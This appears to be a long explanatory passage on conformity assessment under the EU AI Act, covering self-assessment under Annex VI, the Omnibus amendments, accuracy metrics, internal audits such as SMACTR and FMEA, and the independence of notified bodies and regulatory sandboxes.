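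Jacobs and colleagues want every assessment to examine both the organisation and the system, and to continue while the system is in use, because a single inspection reveals little about how a company will handle unexpected behaviour. A system can, for example, become more biased over time if its outputs influence the data it later learns from. Their argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after release. For a fixed model with a narrow task, an assessor may learn most of what they need from a thorough examination of the product. A company's procedures are also only indirect evidence, because a company with excellent procedures can still train a poor model.

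### What the Omnibus changed for products

The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have closed this gap by adding a review of the quality management system, but it would also have dropped the provisions on examining the AI system itself. Jacobs and colleagues warned that under module H, a manufacturer could then get approval for its procedures without anyone testing or inspecting the AI system.

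Under the adopted text, the assessment covers both the organisation and the system. The new Article 43(3) applies point 3 of Annex VII, on the quality management system, and points 4.3 to 4.5, on documentation, data, tests and the model. It also applies the retraining rule in point 4.6 and the surveillance provisions in point 5. If the boiler manufacturer uses modules B and F, the notified body must now review the manufacturer's procedures for developing AI as well as the boiler. If a radio equipment manufacturer uses module H, the notified body must examine the AI system as well as the manufacturer's procedures.

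A manufacturer that has only had its products tested may now face its first audit of its organisation, although Recital 18 of the Omnibus calls the change a "technical correction". The recital offers some relief to manufacturers whose product law already requires a quality management system by letting them include the AI Act's elements in it. But a boiler manufacturer that uses modules B and F may have no approved system to extend.

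Where a notified body takes part, the new text therefore addresses most of the criticism. The assessors should also be able to handle both tasks, at least in principle. Jacobs and colleagues found the accreditation standards for these bodies largely suitable. Some bodies that work under module H are accredited as auditors of management systems, but they must also prove that they can make professional judgements about product requirements. It is less certain that someone who can judge radio equipment can also judge a training data set.

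Some manufacturers may assess themselves because they apply harmonised standards. As the previous section explained, it is unclear whether the new review of the quality management system involves a notified body in these cases. If it does not, the amendment adds no outside check for them.

Article 43(3) also does not list the points that create the AI Act's own certificate and require the notified body to assess later changes. The manufacturer instead gets the certificate provided by its product law, and that law determines which changes the manufacturer must report. This may matter little in practice, because Modules B and H1, for example, already require the manufacturer to inform the notified body of modifications that could affect conformity.

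A separate amendment could narrow the examination again. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements of the AI Act for products whose own law gives equal or better protection. The requirements it may limit include those on data, testing and documentation, and Article 17 on quality management. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. It may not reduce the overall level of protection, so it should not remove the review of AI development merely because a product law requires good procedures in the factory. But if it counts a quality system designed for manufacturing as equal to one designed for AI, the omission that Jacobs and colleagues criticised could return for some products.

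## What a provider checks when it assesses its own system

Most providers of systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses assess them themselves, through internal control. Annex VI, which the Omnibus did not amend, requires three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that the system's design and development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

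Annex VI is much shorter than the procedure for notified bodies. It needs no rules on access to data or models, since the provider already has both, and it has no equivalent of a refused certificate. According to AESIA, a provider that has carried out the three checks has completed and passed the assessment. A provider that finds a fault should correct it before release, but Annex VI does not require the provider to tell anyone about it.

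### The three checks on a CV-screening tool

Consider again the company that trained its CV-screening tool on applications to offices in three large cities and plans to sell it nationwide.

The company first checks its quality management system. Serban and colleagues set out the 13 elements listed in Article 17, which include procedures for design control, data management, testing, incident reporting and record-keeping, and a framework that makes named managers and staff accountable. The evidence is the company's written policies, procedures and instructions. For this tool, the data procedure matters most. It might tell staff to remove duplicates and incomplete records but not to compare the applicants in the data with those that future customers will receive. Article 17 requires a data procedure but does not prescribe that comparison, so the company could mark the element as complete and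 still miss the fault.

Small and medium-sized companies may have less to demonstrate, because the official text of the Omnibus lets them meet some elements in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Only microenterprises had this option before.

AESIA divides the second check, on the technical documentation, into four steps:

1. Collect all the technical documentation.
2. Check that it covers each requirement in Articles 8 to 15.
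3. Assess the system against each requirement, using document checks, trials or tests as appropriate.
4. Record how the assessment was done.

A reviewer can easily check logging by running the tool and looking at the log. Checking the data is harder, because the reviewer must decide whether applications from three cities are "sufficiently representative" for employers everywhere. The test report will look reassuring because the test data came from the same offices. A more demanding reviewer would obtain CVs from employers in smaller towns and see how the tool ranks applicants with vocational qualifications. But Annex VI only requires the provider to examine the information in the documentation, and AESIA's guide is not binding, so the provider decides how thorough the check is.

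For the third check, the reviewer compares the documentation with what the team did. Dated design records, data set versions and test logs would be useful evidence. If, according to the documentation, the team set its 5% limit on badly ranked applicants before testing, the reviewer can compare the date of that decision with the date of the first results. The documentation also includes the post-market monitoring plan, so the reviewer should confirm that the company has set up what the plan describes, such as a way for employers to report odd rankings. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

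AESIA advises providers to give the third check to staff with suitable qualifications and knowledge of the system. It does not ask that these staff be independent, so a member of the development team could do the check. This check comes closest to examining past design decisions, but it covers only their consistency with the documentation. If all the training data came from three cities and the documentation accurately records this, the tool passes the check.

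### What the provider signs and who can see the records

The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, by hand or electronically, and keeps it for ten years after the system's release. Serban and colleagues list what the declaration must contain, including the standards the provider used and a statement that the provider alone is responsible for the declaration. Because a CV-screening tool processes personal data, its declaration must also state that the tool complies with EU data protection law.

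Software can carry a digital CE mark, which users must be able to reach easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so an employer who finds no number can conclude that no notified body assessed the tool. The provider also registers the system in an EU database. *EU AI Act conformity assessment explained* (Langley, 2026) lists this registration among the results of the assessment, along with the technical file, declaration and mark.

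The provider must document the whole procedure and give the records to the market surveillance authority on request, but it does not have to send them to an authority before release. The market surveillance authority must keep the records confidential. If the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office acts as the market surveillance authority, and the Omnibus allows the Office to inspect premises, question staff and order the provider to retain documents.

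Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain records they need for their work. They ask the market surveillance authority, which must request the records from the provider if necessary. The article gives no such right to rejected applicants or journalists.

### A self-certification from start to finish

Providers of listed systems do not have to complete an assessment until December 2027, so there is little evidence of how internal control works in practice. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a comparable assessment of the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a visitor's expression and a film changes in response. They used a catalogue of detailed questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It covers fairness,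 autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection, but they had time to assess only reliability and fairness.

In earlier work they had applied the catalogue to the original software, EmoPy. Nobody maintained EmoPy any more, so they could record its faults but not correct them. For the new study they rebuilt the model, used that version as a baseline, improved it and repeated the assessment.

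The baseline model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right for 53.88% of the validation images, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The accuracy figures did not measure how certain the model was. The researchers tested this and found that its confidence was only about 27%, barely more than if it had no preference among the four emotions. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four categories. The training images also came without information on race, gender or age, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for different groups. The researchers estimated these characteristics with a software tool and found that white and middle-aged faces dominated.

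They then added a third image collection, bringing the total to 23,630 images, and labelled the images by race, gender and age group. They created altered copies that simulated poor lighting, blur and head coverings. They also replaced the network, which had about 1,700 adjustable parameters, with one that had more than 300,000, and gave rarer emotions more weight in training.

The new model reached 68.19% accuracy on its test images, above the researchers' minimum of 60%. Its confidence rose to 78.7% and its entropy fell to 0.53. Accuracy was 69.78% for female faces and 66.22% for male faces. It was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people. The researchers judged these gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

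The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so better training may not explain the whole increase. If 78.7% is the average confidence across all predictions, the new model is overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time. The researchers do not explain why 60% was the right minimum.

The most awkward result was the 45.61% accuracy for people aged 70 and over, well below that minimum. The researchers did not fix this because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the problem would need fixing before certification for other uses. Even so, in their final assessment they described the gaps as acceptable in every category they tested. An outside assessor might have accepted the explanation, but would probably have asked for a restriction in the instructions.

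Autischer and colleagues give two main reasons why the exercise does not amount to legal compliance. First, the harmonised standards were unfinished, so the system could not have a presumption of conformity. Second, the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor the procedure the Act requires. A provider would still need a quality management system, full technical documentation, post-market monitoring and a formal assessment ending in a declaration. It would also have to check that the intended use was not a banned use of emotion recognition.

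The lack of standards is a bigger obstacle for an emotion recognition system than for a CV-screening tool, because a notified body must assess biometric systems until standards or common specifications exist.

The study still gives some support to checking early. The researchers used the catalogue's questions to find faults that weren't visible in the accuracy figures, and they found that they produced useful documentation as they worked. But they set out to improve the model and had no product to launch, so the study can't show how a company under commercial pressure would behave.

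### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

The problem extends beyond the unexplained 60% minimum. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that determine whether a system reaches it: the metrics, the balance between them, the method of measuring them and the acceptance threshold. Its example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, software that never detected it could still be right in almost every case. A notified body would probably assess such software because it is a medical device, but the provider of a CV-screening tool makes the same choices without a notified body.

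Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 are qualified. The table compares three invented tools. Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, and recall is the share of qualified applicants who are shortlisted.

| Tool | Shortlisted | Qualified among them | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 97% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 100 | 45 | 94% | 45% | 90% |
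| C | 0 | 0 | 95% | None to measure | 0% |

Tool C rejects every applicant, yet it is more accurate than tool B. An employer who wants a short list may prefer tool A, but qualified applicants have a better chance with tool B.

The provider could combine precision and recall into a single F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, tool A scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. With β = 2, which favours recall, tool B scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. The choice of β determines which tool looks better, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell what the provider gave up. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that separate figures make this choice more visible.

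The third choice concerns the test data and the uncertainty of the result. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of groups the same in the training and test data. This becomes difficult with many characteristics, and a sample balanced by age and by sex may still contain very few older women. Stratified sampling also cannot add applicants from towns that the original data left out. Small samples also make results uncertain. If tool B's recall of 90% is based on 50 qualified applicants, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 82% and 98%.

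Finally, the provider sets the threshold. It could require the tool to match an average recruiter or the best one, and apply the threshold to all applicants together or to each group separately. If the provider requires recall of at least 85%, tool B passes based on its estimate of 90%, but fails if the lower end of the range must also reach 85%.

Annex IV somewhat limits a provider's freedom to choose its metrics. The provider must justify them in the technical documentation and report accuracy for the relevant groups, so an authority can question its choices later. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe metrics for particular uses or specify what a justification should look like. They expect the planned standard on accuracy and robustness to describe procedures and leave the hardest value judgements to providers, partly because standards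 bodies tend to avoid such questions and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates.

### The check that some deployers must make

Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do this for any system listed in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* explains that the duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

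A city council that buys the CV-screening tool must therefore carry out this assessment, but an ordinary private retailer doesn't have to. A private hospital apparently must as well, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* page includes healthcare among the public services that private organisations may provide.

The deployer describes how it will use the system, who will be affected, what specific harm to their rights could result, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27* summary. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire template to simplify the work.

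The council is independent of the provider and knows its own applicants, so it may notice that many have vocational qualifications and ask how well the tool ranks such people. But it depends on the provider's instructions for the answer, and by then the provider has already released the tool. The council can refuse to use it or add human checks, but it can't retrain the model.

### Should providers assess their own systems?

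The EU's legislators partly justified internal control by citing a shortage of suitable assessors. AESIA reported in December 2025 that no notified body yet existed under the AI Act. Providers that use internal control also avoid the long wait for a notified body's decision.

A provider also knows its system better than an outsider does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders find it harder to assess the choice of metrics because their access and resources may be limited. They conclude that providers should document these choices carefully, not that outsiders should stop assessing them.

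Liability gives providers a reason to be honest. Serban and colleagues note that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that breaching the high-risk requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million. But a provider that uses a notified body signs the same declaration, so this incentive is not unique to self-assessment.

The main objection to self-assessment is that the provider has a conflict of interest. Autischer and colleagues concede that independent certification would provide additional validation. In their own study, the same people built the model, set the minimum it had to meet and decided that it passed despite poor results for older faces. They published those results, but a company can keep similar ones in its files unless an authority asks for them.

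Internal control also lacks regular outside surveillance. According to AESIA, only providers that use a notified body face periodic audits of their quality management system, and the notified body may test the AI system again during these audits. Jacobs and colleagues argue for continued assessment during use, and their argument applies equally to a recruitment tool whose applicants change over time.

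The shortage of assessors is a good reason for internal control only while the shortage lasts. A provider's knowledge of its system is a reason to involve its staff in an assessment, but they can contribute without deciding the outcome. The Commission must consider how well internal control has worked before it extends outside assessment to more systems. This will be hard to judge unless authorities request and compare providers' records, because careful and careless self-assessments lead to the same declaration and CE mark.

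## Internal audits during development

Annex VI lists what a provider must verify before release, but it does not require anyone to check design decisions while they are still easy to change. In an internal audit, the company's own audit team can do this by following a project from the first proposal to the decision on launch. The best-known design for such an audit comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). Eight of its nine authors worked at Google, so they knew a large developer from the inside, but their employer had an interest in companies checking themselves.

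Under this method, auditors compare a project with the company's declared ethical principles, because no agreed standards for AI existed when the method was developed. A provider covered by the AI Act could use the same method with Articles 9 to 15 as the criteria.

### Why external audits come late

People outside a company usually examine an AI system after its release, when it may already have harmed users. They can send inputs to the system and record the outputs, but companies often protect their training data and intermediate models (earlier versions of the trained model) as trade secrets. Raji and colleagues argue that a company's own auditors can examine both, trace a fault to its cause, and advise management to abandon a product before anyone uses it.

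One external audit they cite is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Buolamwini and Gebru, which tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In April and May 2017, the two researchers examined products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ already offered to customers. None of the three companies described its training data or reported how its product performed on existing public tests. The researchers therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled the classification of their skin types. These were the error rates:

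| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's product was wrong for about one in three darker-skinned women but only three in 1,000 lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only the overall figures might have thought all three products fairly reliable.

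A team inside one of these companies could have found the problem before release, but access to the data would not have been enough. Someone also had to think of labelling the faces by skin type and comparing the groups, because the overall error rate could hide the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru found that only 4.4% of the people in one existing test set, a US government collection, were darker-skinned women. Misclassifying 34.7% of them would have added only about 1.5 percentage points to a product's overall error on that test. Much of the method that Raji and colleagues propose is designed to make a team consider such comparisons.

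### The five stages of SMACTR

The method is called SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document the project or audit produces.

| Stage | Inputs | Documents produced | Who acts | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, company principles | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment | Auditors and an ethics review board, using the product team's plans | Which harms to investigate |
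| Mapping | Existing project records, interviews with staff | List of people involved, maps of the system and its development, first analysis of possible failures | Auditors, with engineers and managers | Which risks to test first |
| Artifact collection | Records from development | Completed checklist, model cards, datasheets | Engineers supply the records and auditors check them | Whether the records are complete enough to begin testing |
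| Testing | The system, its records and the list of risks | Test results, chart of ethical risks | Auditors | How serious each risk is |
| Reflection | Everything from the earlier stages | Plan for reducing risks, design history file, audit report | Auditors and engineers draft the plan, and management decides | Whether to launch, change, delay or cancel |

A model card describes what a model is for, its limits and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet gives similar information about a data set, including how the team collected it.

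Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients. One client runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

During scoping, the auditors read the client's request and ask whom the product might harm. They barely examine the software at this stage. The stakes seem low because the worst outcome appears to be that the booth annoys some customers by failing to respond to them.

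During mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for each part of the project, interview the engineers and list ways the detector could fail. They find that the booth's design would exclude some customers, because autistic people may show emotions differently and some cultures have different expectations about smiling in photographs.

The engineers then hand over their documents. They trained the detector on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. According to the datasheet, 58.1% of the people in it are women, which seems balanced enough, but 77.8% are 45 or younger. (The paper also describes 85.8% as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned, but these figures are probably swapped.) After reading the model card, the auditors notice that someone might misuse the detector by treating a smile as evidence that a customer is happy.

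In the testing stage, the auditors give the detector images chosen to provoke the failures on their list. The detector performs worse for groups that are rare in the training data. The auditors rate each risk as high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity, and add a privacy risk because the booth processes faces.

In the final stage, the auditors and engineers discuss remedies. They could add images of underrepresented groups and retrain the model. They could also treat a smile as a pose and not as a sign of emotion. This distinction also matters in the EU, where software that infers emotions from faces is high-risk. They could keep the automatic trigger off until the customer turns it on, and add a notice explaining how the company stores the pictures. Once the team has made the agreed changes, Company X can approve the product.

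The consultancy's other fictional client wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues think management might suspend or cancel this project. A notified body can refuse to certify a system that doesn't meet the requirements, but it doesn't decide whether the company should build the system at all.

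### Ranking possible failures

For the list of failures, Raji and colleagues borrow a tool from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers in aerospace, chemicals and medical devices use it to look for foreseeable failures in a design. They write down how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, what effects it would have and which existing controls might prevent or detect it. Smartsheet's *FMEA Matrix Document Template* (2024) shows the usual columns, including three for scores: severity, occurrence and detection. Teams commonly score each from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means that existing checks would probably miss the failure. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

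risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Consider the company that trained its CV-screening tool on applications to offices in three large cities. Its analysis might include these rows, with invented scores:

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool ranks applicants with vocational qualifications erratically | 7 | 8 | 9 | 504 |
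| Tool misreads dates in scanned CVs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Tool does not log a ranking | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The first failure gets a high detection score because the test data come from the same three offices as the training data. The team could gather applications from smaller towns, retrain the tool and test it on separate applicants from those towns. Occurrence and detection might then each fall to 3, which would reduce the number from 504 to 63. Severity would stay at 7 because a wrong ranking would harm an applicant as much as before.

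The result depends heavily on who gives the scores. An engineer who trusted the accuracy figures might give the first failure a 2 for occurrence and a 2 for detection. The number would then be 28, and the team would deal with the scanned CVs first. An auditor from another department helps mainly by asking what the engineer's scores are based on.

Multiplying the scores can also hide serious risks. A failure with a severity of 10 and scores of 2 for occurrence and detection gets only 40, less than the misread dates. A sensible team would therefore look at every very severe failure, whatever the product.

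As far as Raji and colleagues knew in 2020, nobody had used FMEA to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products. Their risk chart combines only likelihood and severity, so it would not show that the existing tests were likely to miss the problem with vocational qualifications.

This kind of analysis covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics say purely risk-based methods miss the most profound effects of new technology, and they mention the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest adding open "what if" questions and including independent experts and people from marginalised groups in the ethical review.

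### Keeping a record of design decisions

The second borrowed tool is the design history file. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that American law required makers of medical devices to document the inputs, outputs, reviews, tests and changes at every stage of design. The makers kept the evidence in this file, along with a risk analysis that they updated whenever they discovered new risks.

Raji and colleagues propose an algorithmic version that would gather the documents from all five stages, so that a reader could reconstruct the main decisions. For the CV-screening tool, a January entry could name the three offices that supplied the data, the other sources the team considered, why it rejected them and who decided. An assessor who opened the file in November would know what the alternatives had been, even if the decision-maker had left.

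A history file is more reliable than documentation assembled just before release if people add to it as they work. But Raji and colleagues concede that project documents are often scattered or missing. In some cases, their auditors would ask the product team to write the missing documents afterwards, or would write them themselves. A file completed this way may depend on memory as much as one assembled before a legal deadline. This problem is likely to be common because AI developers tend to work in fast, repeated cycles and document less than aircraft manufacturers do.

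### Earlier checks and better access

If a team chooses its training data in January, an audit in February checks that choice nine months earlier than an audit in November would. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, cite an estimate that a software bug found in testing can cost up to 15 times as much to fix as one found in design. The estimate dates from 2010 and concerns ordinary software, so it is only a rough guide for AI.

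SMACTR does not guarantee such an early check. In the photo booth example, the auditors study the training data in the third stage, when the engineers have already trained the model. No customer has been harmed, but the company must train the model again. In the child abuse example, the auditors recognise the stakes in the first two stages, but management considers cancelling only in the last. SMACTR does allow a company to get the full benefit by having auditors read the datasheet before training begins and letting them recommend cancellation at any stage.

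*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that external auditors can also audit a system before deployment, and that waiting until afterwards may delay repairs and let harm spread. Internal auditors are easier to involve early because they already work at the company.

How much more internal auditors can see also depends on whom they are compared with. Raji and colleagues were thinking of outside researchers who can see only a product's outputs. A notified body can see much more, so an internal team adds most where no notified body takes part, as with the CV-screening tool.

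Even an internal team cannot examine everything if the company buys components from others. Mökander and Floridi followed an audit at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, where neither staff nor auditors had full information about the data behind systems from outside suppliers. One participant had asked a partner for training data but did not get it. A provider that builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model could have the same problem.

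### Independence, publication and the power to refuse

Raji and colleagues say that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, which makes independence difficult. They warn that an audit can turn into reputation management, and ask auditors to be aware of their own biases and the company's. They add that in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audit is only one part of a wider system of required checks.

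An auditor's awareness of their own bias is a weak safeguard if the head of the product department sets their pay. SMACTR requires a dedicated team but does not require it to be separate from other departments, as EU product law does for accredited in-house bodies.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than internal teams but have serious trouble getting the data and information they need. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) likewise notes that external auditors may be more separate from the organisation, while internal auditors may know more about the system and its development.

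Another weakness is that the company decides whether to release the documents from a SMACTR audit. The audit ends in a report for the company's leadership and product teams, though Raji and colleagues hope that third parties will use the documents too. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. *Outsider Oversight* criticises laws and bills that rely on audits which the companies under review commission, pay for and control.

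There is some evidence that publicity leads companies to act. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three Gender Shades products in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, did worse on the same test, with error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. The comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement, because the named companies may have been planning new versions anyway, and they knew which test the researchers had used. Still, their products improved most for the group for which their error rates had been highest.

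Finally, an internal auditor may find a serious fault and be unable to stop the release. Raji and colleagues write that an audit can "inform" a decision to abandon a product, which leaves the decision to management. They also don't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable. They would like thresholds like those in safety engineering but admit that these are hard to set. Without a threshold fixed in advance, managers can accept a poor result by calling the risk tolerable. *AI auditing* (2024) finds that, for audits in general, the balance of power between auditors and the organisations they examine is among the strongest influences on whether an audit has any effect.

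### What companies do in practice

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) reports on 2022 interviews with 34 auditors in seven countries. The auditors' work broadly followed the stages of SMACTR, but its depth varied a lot. Most concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and they consulted technical staff far more often than the public or vulnerable groups. Almost all their reports were for internal readers. Some auditors also built models to improve the client's results, which would make it harder for them to judge those models independently later.

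The study covers internal auditors less than consultants, since only five of the 23 organisations had people in internal auditing roles. Two thirds of the people the researchers invited did not take part, and those who did may have been more committed to auditing than the rest.

In late 2021, AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated an audit that an outside firm carried out. It took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, but Mökander and Floridi call it relatively light. The auditors interviewed managers and reviewed sample documents but did not examine code, data sets or model outputs, and one participant questioned what this had to do with AI.

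The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the company's principles with their teams and to develop ways of showing that they followed them. But a review of procedures cannot show how a particular model behaves. The auditors also relied on the business to choose which projects to examine closely, because the company had no complete inventory of its AI systems. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the researchers disclose as a possible influence on their findings.

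Few developers of the most capable general-purpose models had publicly committed to internal audit by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies twelve companies had published on catastrophic risks. For internal audit, Microsoft received 50%, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 25% each, and Google DeepMind and xAI 10% each. The other seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, received 0%. Even for Microsoft, it was unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedures.

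Scores for external review were somewhat higher, at 90% for G42 and 75% for Anthropic, though Anthropic's commitment covered only compliance with procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Ten scored at least 50% for describing how they would decide whether to develop or deploy a model. Most had therefore set out a decision procedure but had not committed to having an independent internal team check it.

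These scores measure published promises about catastrophic risks, not what companies do or how they review products such as recruitment tools. A company may have internal auditors without mentioning them, or promise an audit and never carry it out.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement that would address some of the concerns about independence. A chief audit executive inside the company would propose an audit plan for the board to approve, and the audit function would report directly to the board. It could hire outside specialists for particular reviews while its own staff handled the most sensitive information. Listed companies and banks already have internal audit functions of this kind. The board would learn about a fault even if the product department preferred not to report it, but the board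 could still approve the release.

The proposal distinguishes audits of the model, of the technical and organisational systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but also to cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they reveal less about the model.

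Audits could be too slow to keep up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. AstraZeneca's audit took 98 days and did not test any models. An audit of that length that began with one release would barely finish before the next, and about three models would be released between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore also consider quarterly, rapid and continuous audits, though these place more demands on development and safety teams. Their paper proposes a design but reports no results from a company that has tried it.

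No published study appears to have measured whether internal audits lead to fewer faults or less harm from released AI systems. Raji and colleagues illustrated their method only with invented clients. Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the difficulties of auditing rather than measure its effects on AI systems. Many of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed had no specific measure of success, and one said that several systems her organisation had audited were no longer in use, so nobody could audit them again.

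A useful study would compare the faults that internal auditors recorded before release with those that users and outside researchers found later, and establish how management responded to each. Only the companies have the internal auditors' records. Raji and Buolamwini could measure the effect of an external audit because the products were on sale and the original audit results were public.

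## Bringing outside assessors in before the design is fixed

Internal auditors can check a design decision within weeks, but they work for the company that made it. A company could instead use outside assessors, but if they arrive when the system is finished, they can only accept or reject it, and a rejection may mean retraining. If they arrive while the team is still choosing its data, they can prevent mistakes in that choice. However, they may later have to judge a system built on their own advice and be reluctant to find fault with it, a problem accountants call a self-review threat.

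### What notified bodies may not do

The AI Act deals with this threat mainly by keeping notified bodies out of development. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* page, a notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy.

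Article 31 does not mention contact before an application, but a notified body can presumably explain its procedure, list the documents it needs and describe how it reads a requirement. Medical device law expressly permits a notified body to exchange technical information and regulatory guidance with a manufacturer that is applying for an assessment. In 2022 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, encouraged "structured dialogues" before and during assessments and stated that these are not consultancy.

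The practical distinction is between identifying a fault and designing the remedy. A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons, so identifying a fault can hardly count as consultancy in itself. An assessor could probably tell the company that sells mood-recognition cameras to shops that its plan does not show how it will test the software on people over 70. Recommending a supplier of photographs, or how many more to buy, would come much closer to design. The distinction will often be hard to maintain in conversation, because an engineer who hears that 200 older faces are too few will ask how many would be enough.

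Providers that use internal control have more freedom, because Article 31 binds only notified bodies. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, may hire an outsider at any stage, for advice, review or both. The Act doesn't stop the maker from hiring the same consultant to recommend the training data and then approve it.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a developer work on a system for a limited time under the supervision of a public authority. The idea comes from British financial regulation, where the first one opened in 2016. The amended Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, either alone or jointly with others (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Taking part is voluntary for developers.

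The developer and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, would require the plan to state the project's objectives, its timetable, the legal requirements the project will examine and any safeguards needed to address the risks. The authority then advises on risks, tests and ways of reducing harm. If it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, it can suspend the tests or end the developer's participation.

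Afterwards the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. Notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". The Act does not define either phrase. Under the draft rules, leaving a sandbox does not create a presumption of conformity or give permission to release the system. A notified body could therefore rely on a test the authority supervised and spend less time repeating it, but it must still reach its own conclusion.

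This arrangement partly resolves the dilemma, because one organisation advises and another decides. The draft also encourages developers to talk to a notified body while they are in the sandbox. But the two roles are not fully separate. Genicot (2025), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, points out that the authority running a sandbox may be either a market surveillance authority or a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. A market surveillance authority also acts as the notified body for some biometric systems intended for the police. In those cases, the same authority could guide a developer through the sandbox and later decide whether the system complies. A notified body might also hesitate to contradict an exit report written by the notifying authority that monitors it.

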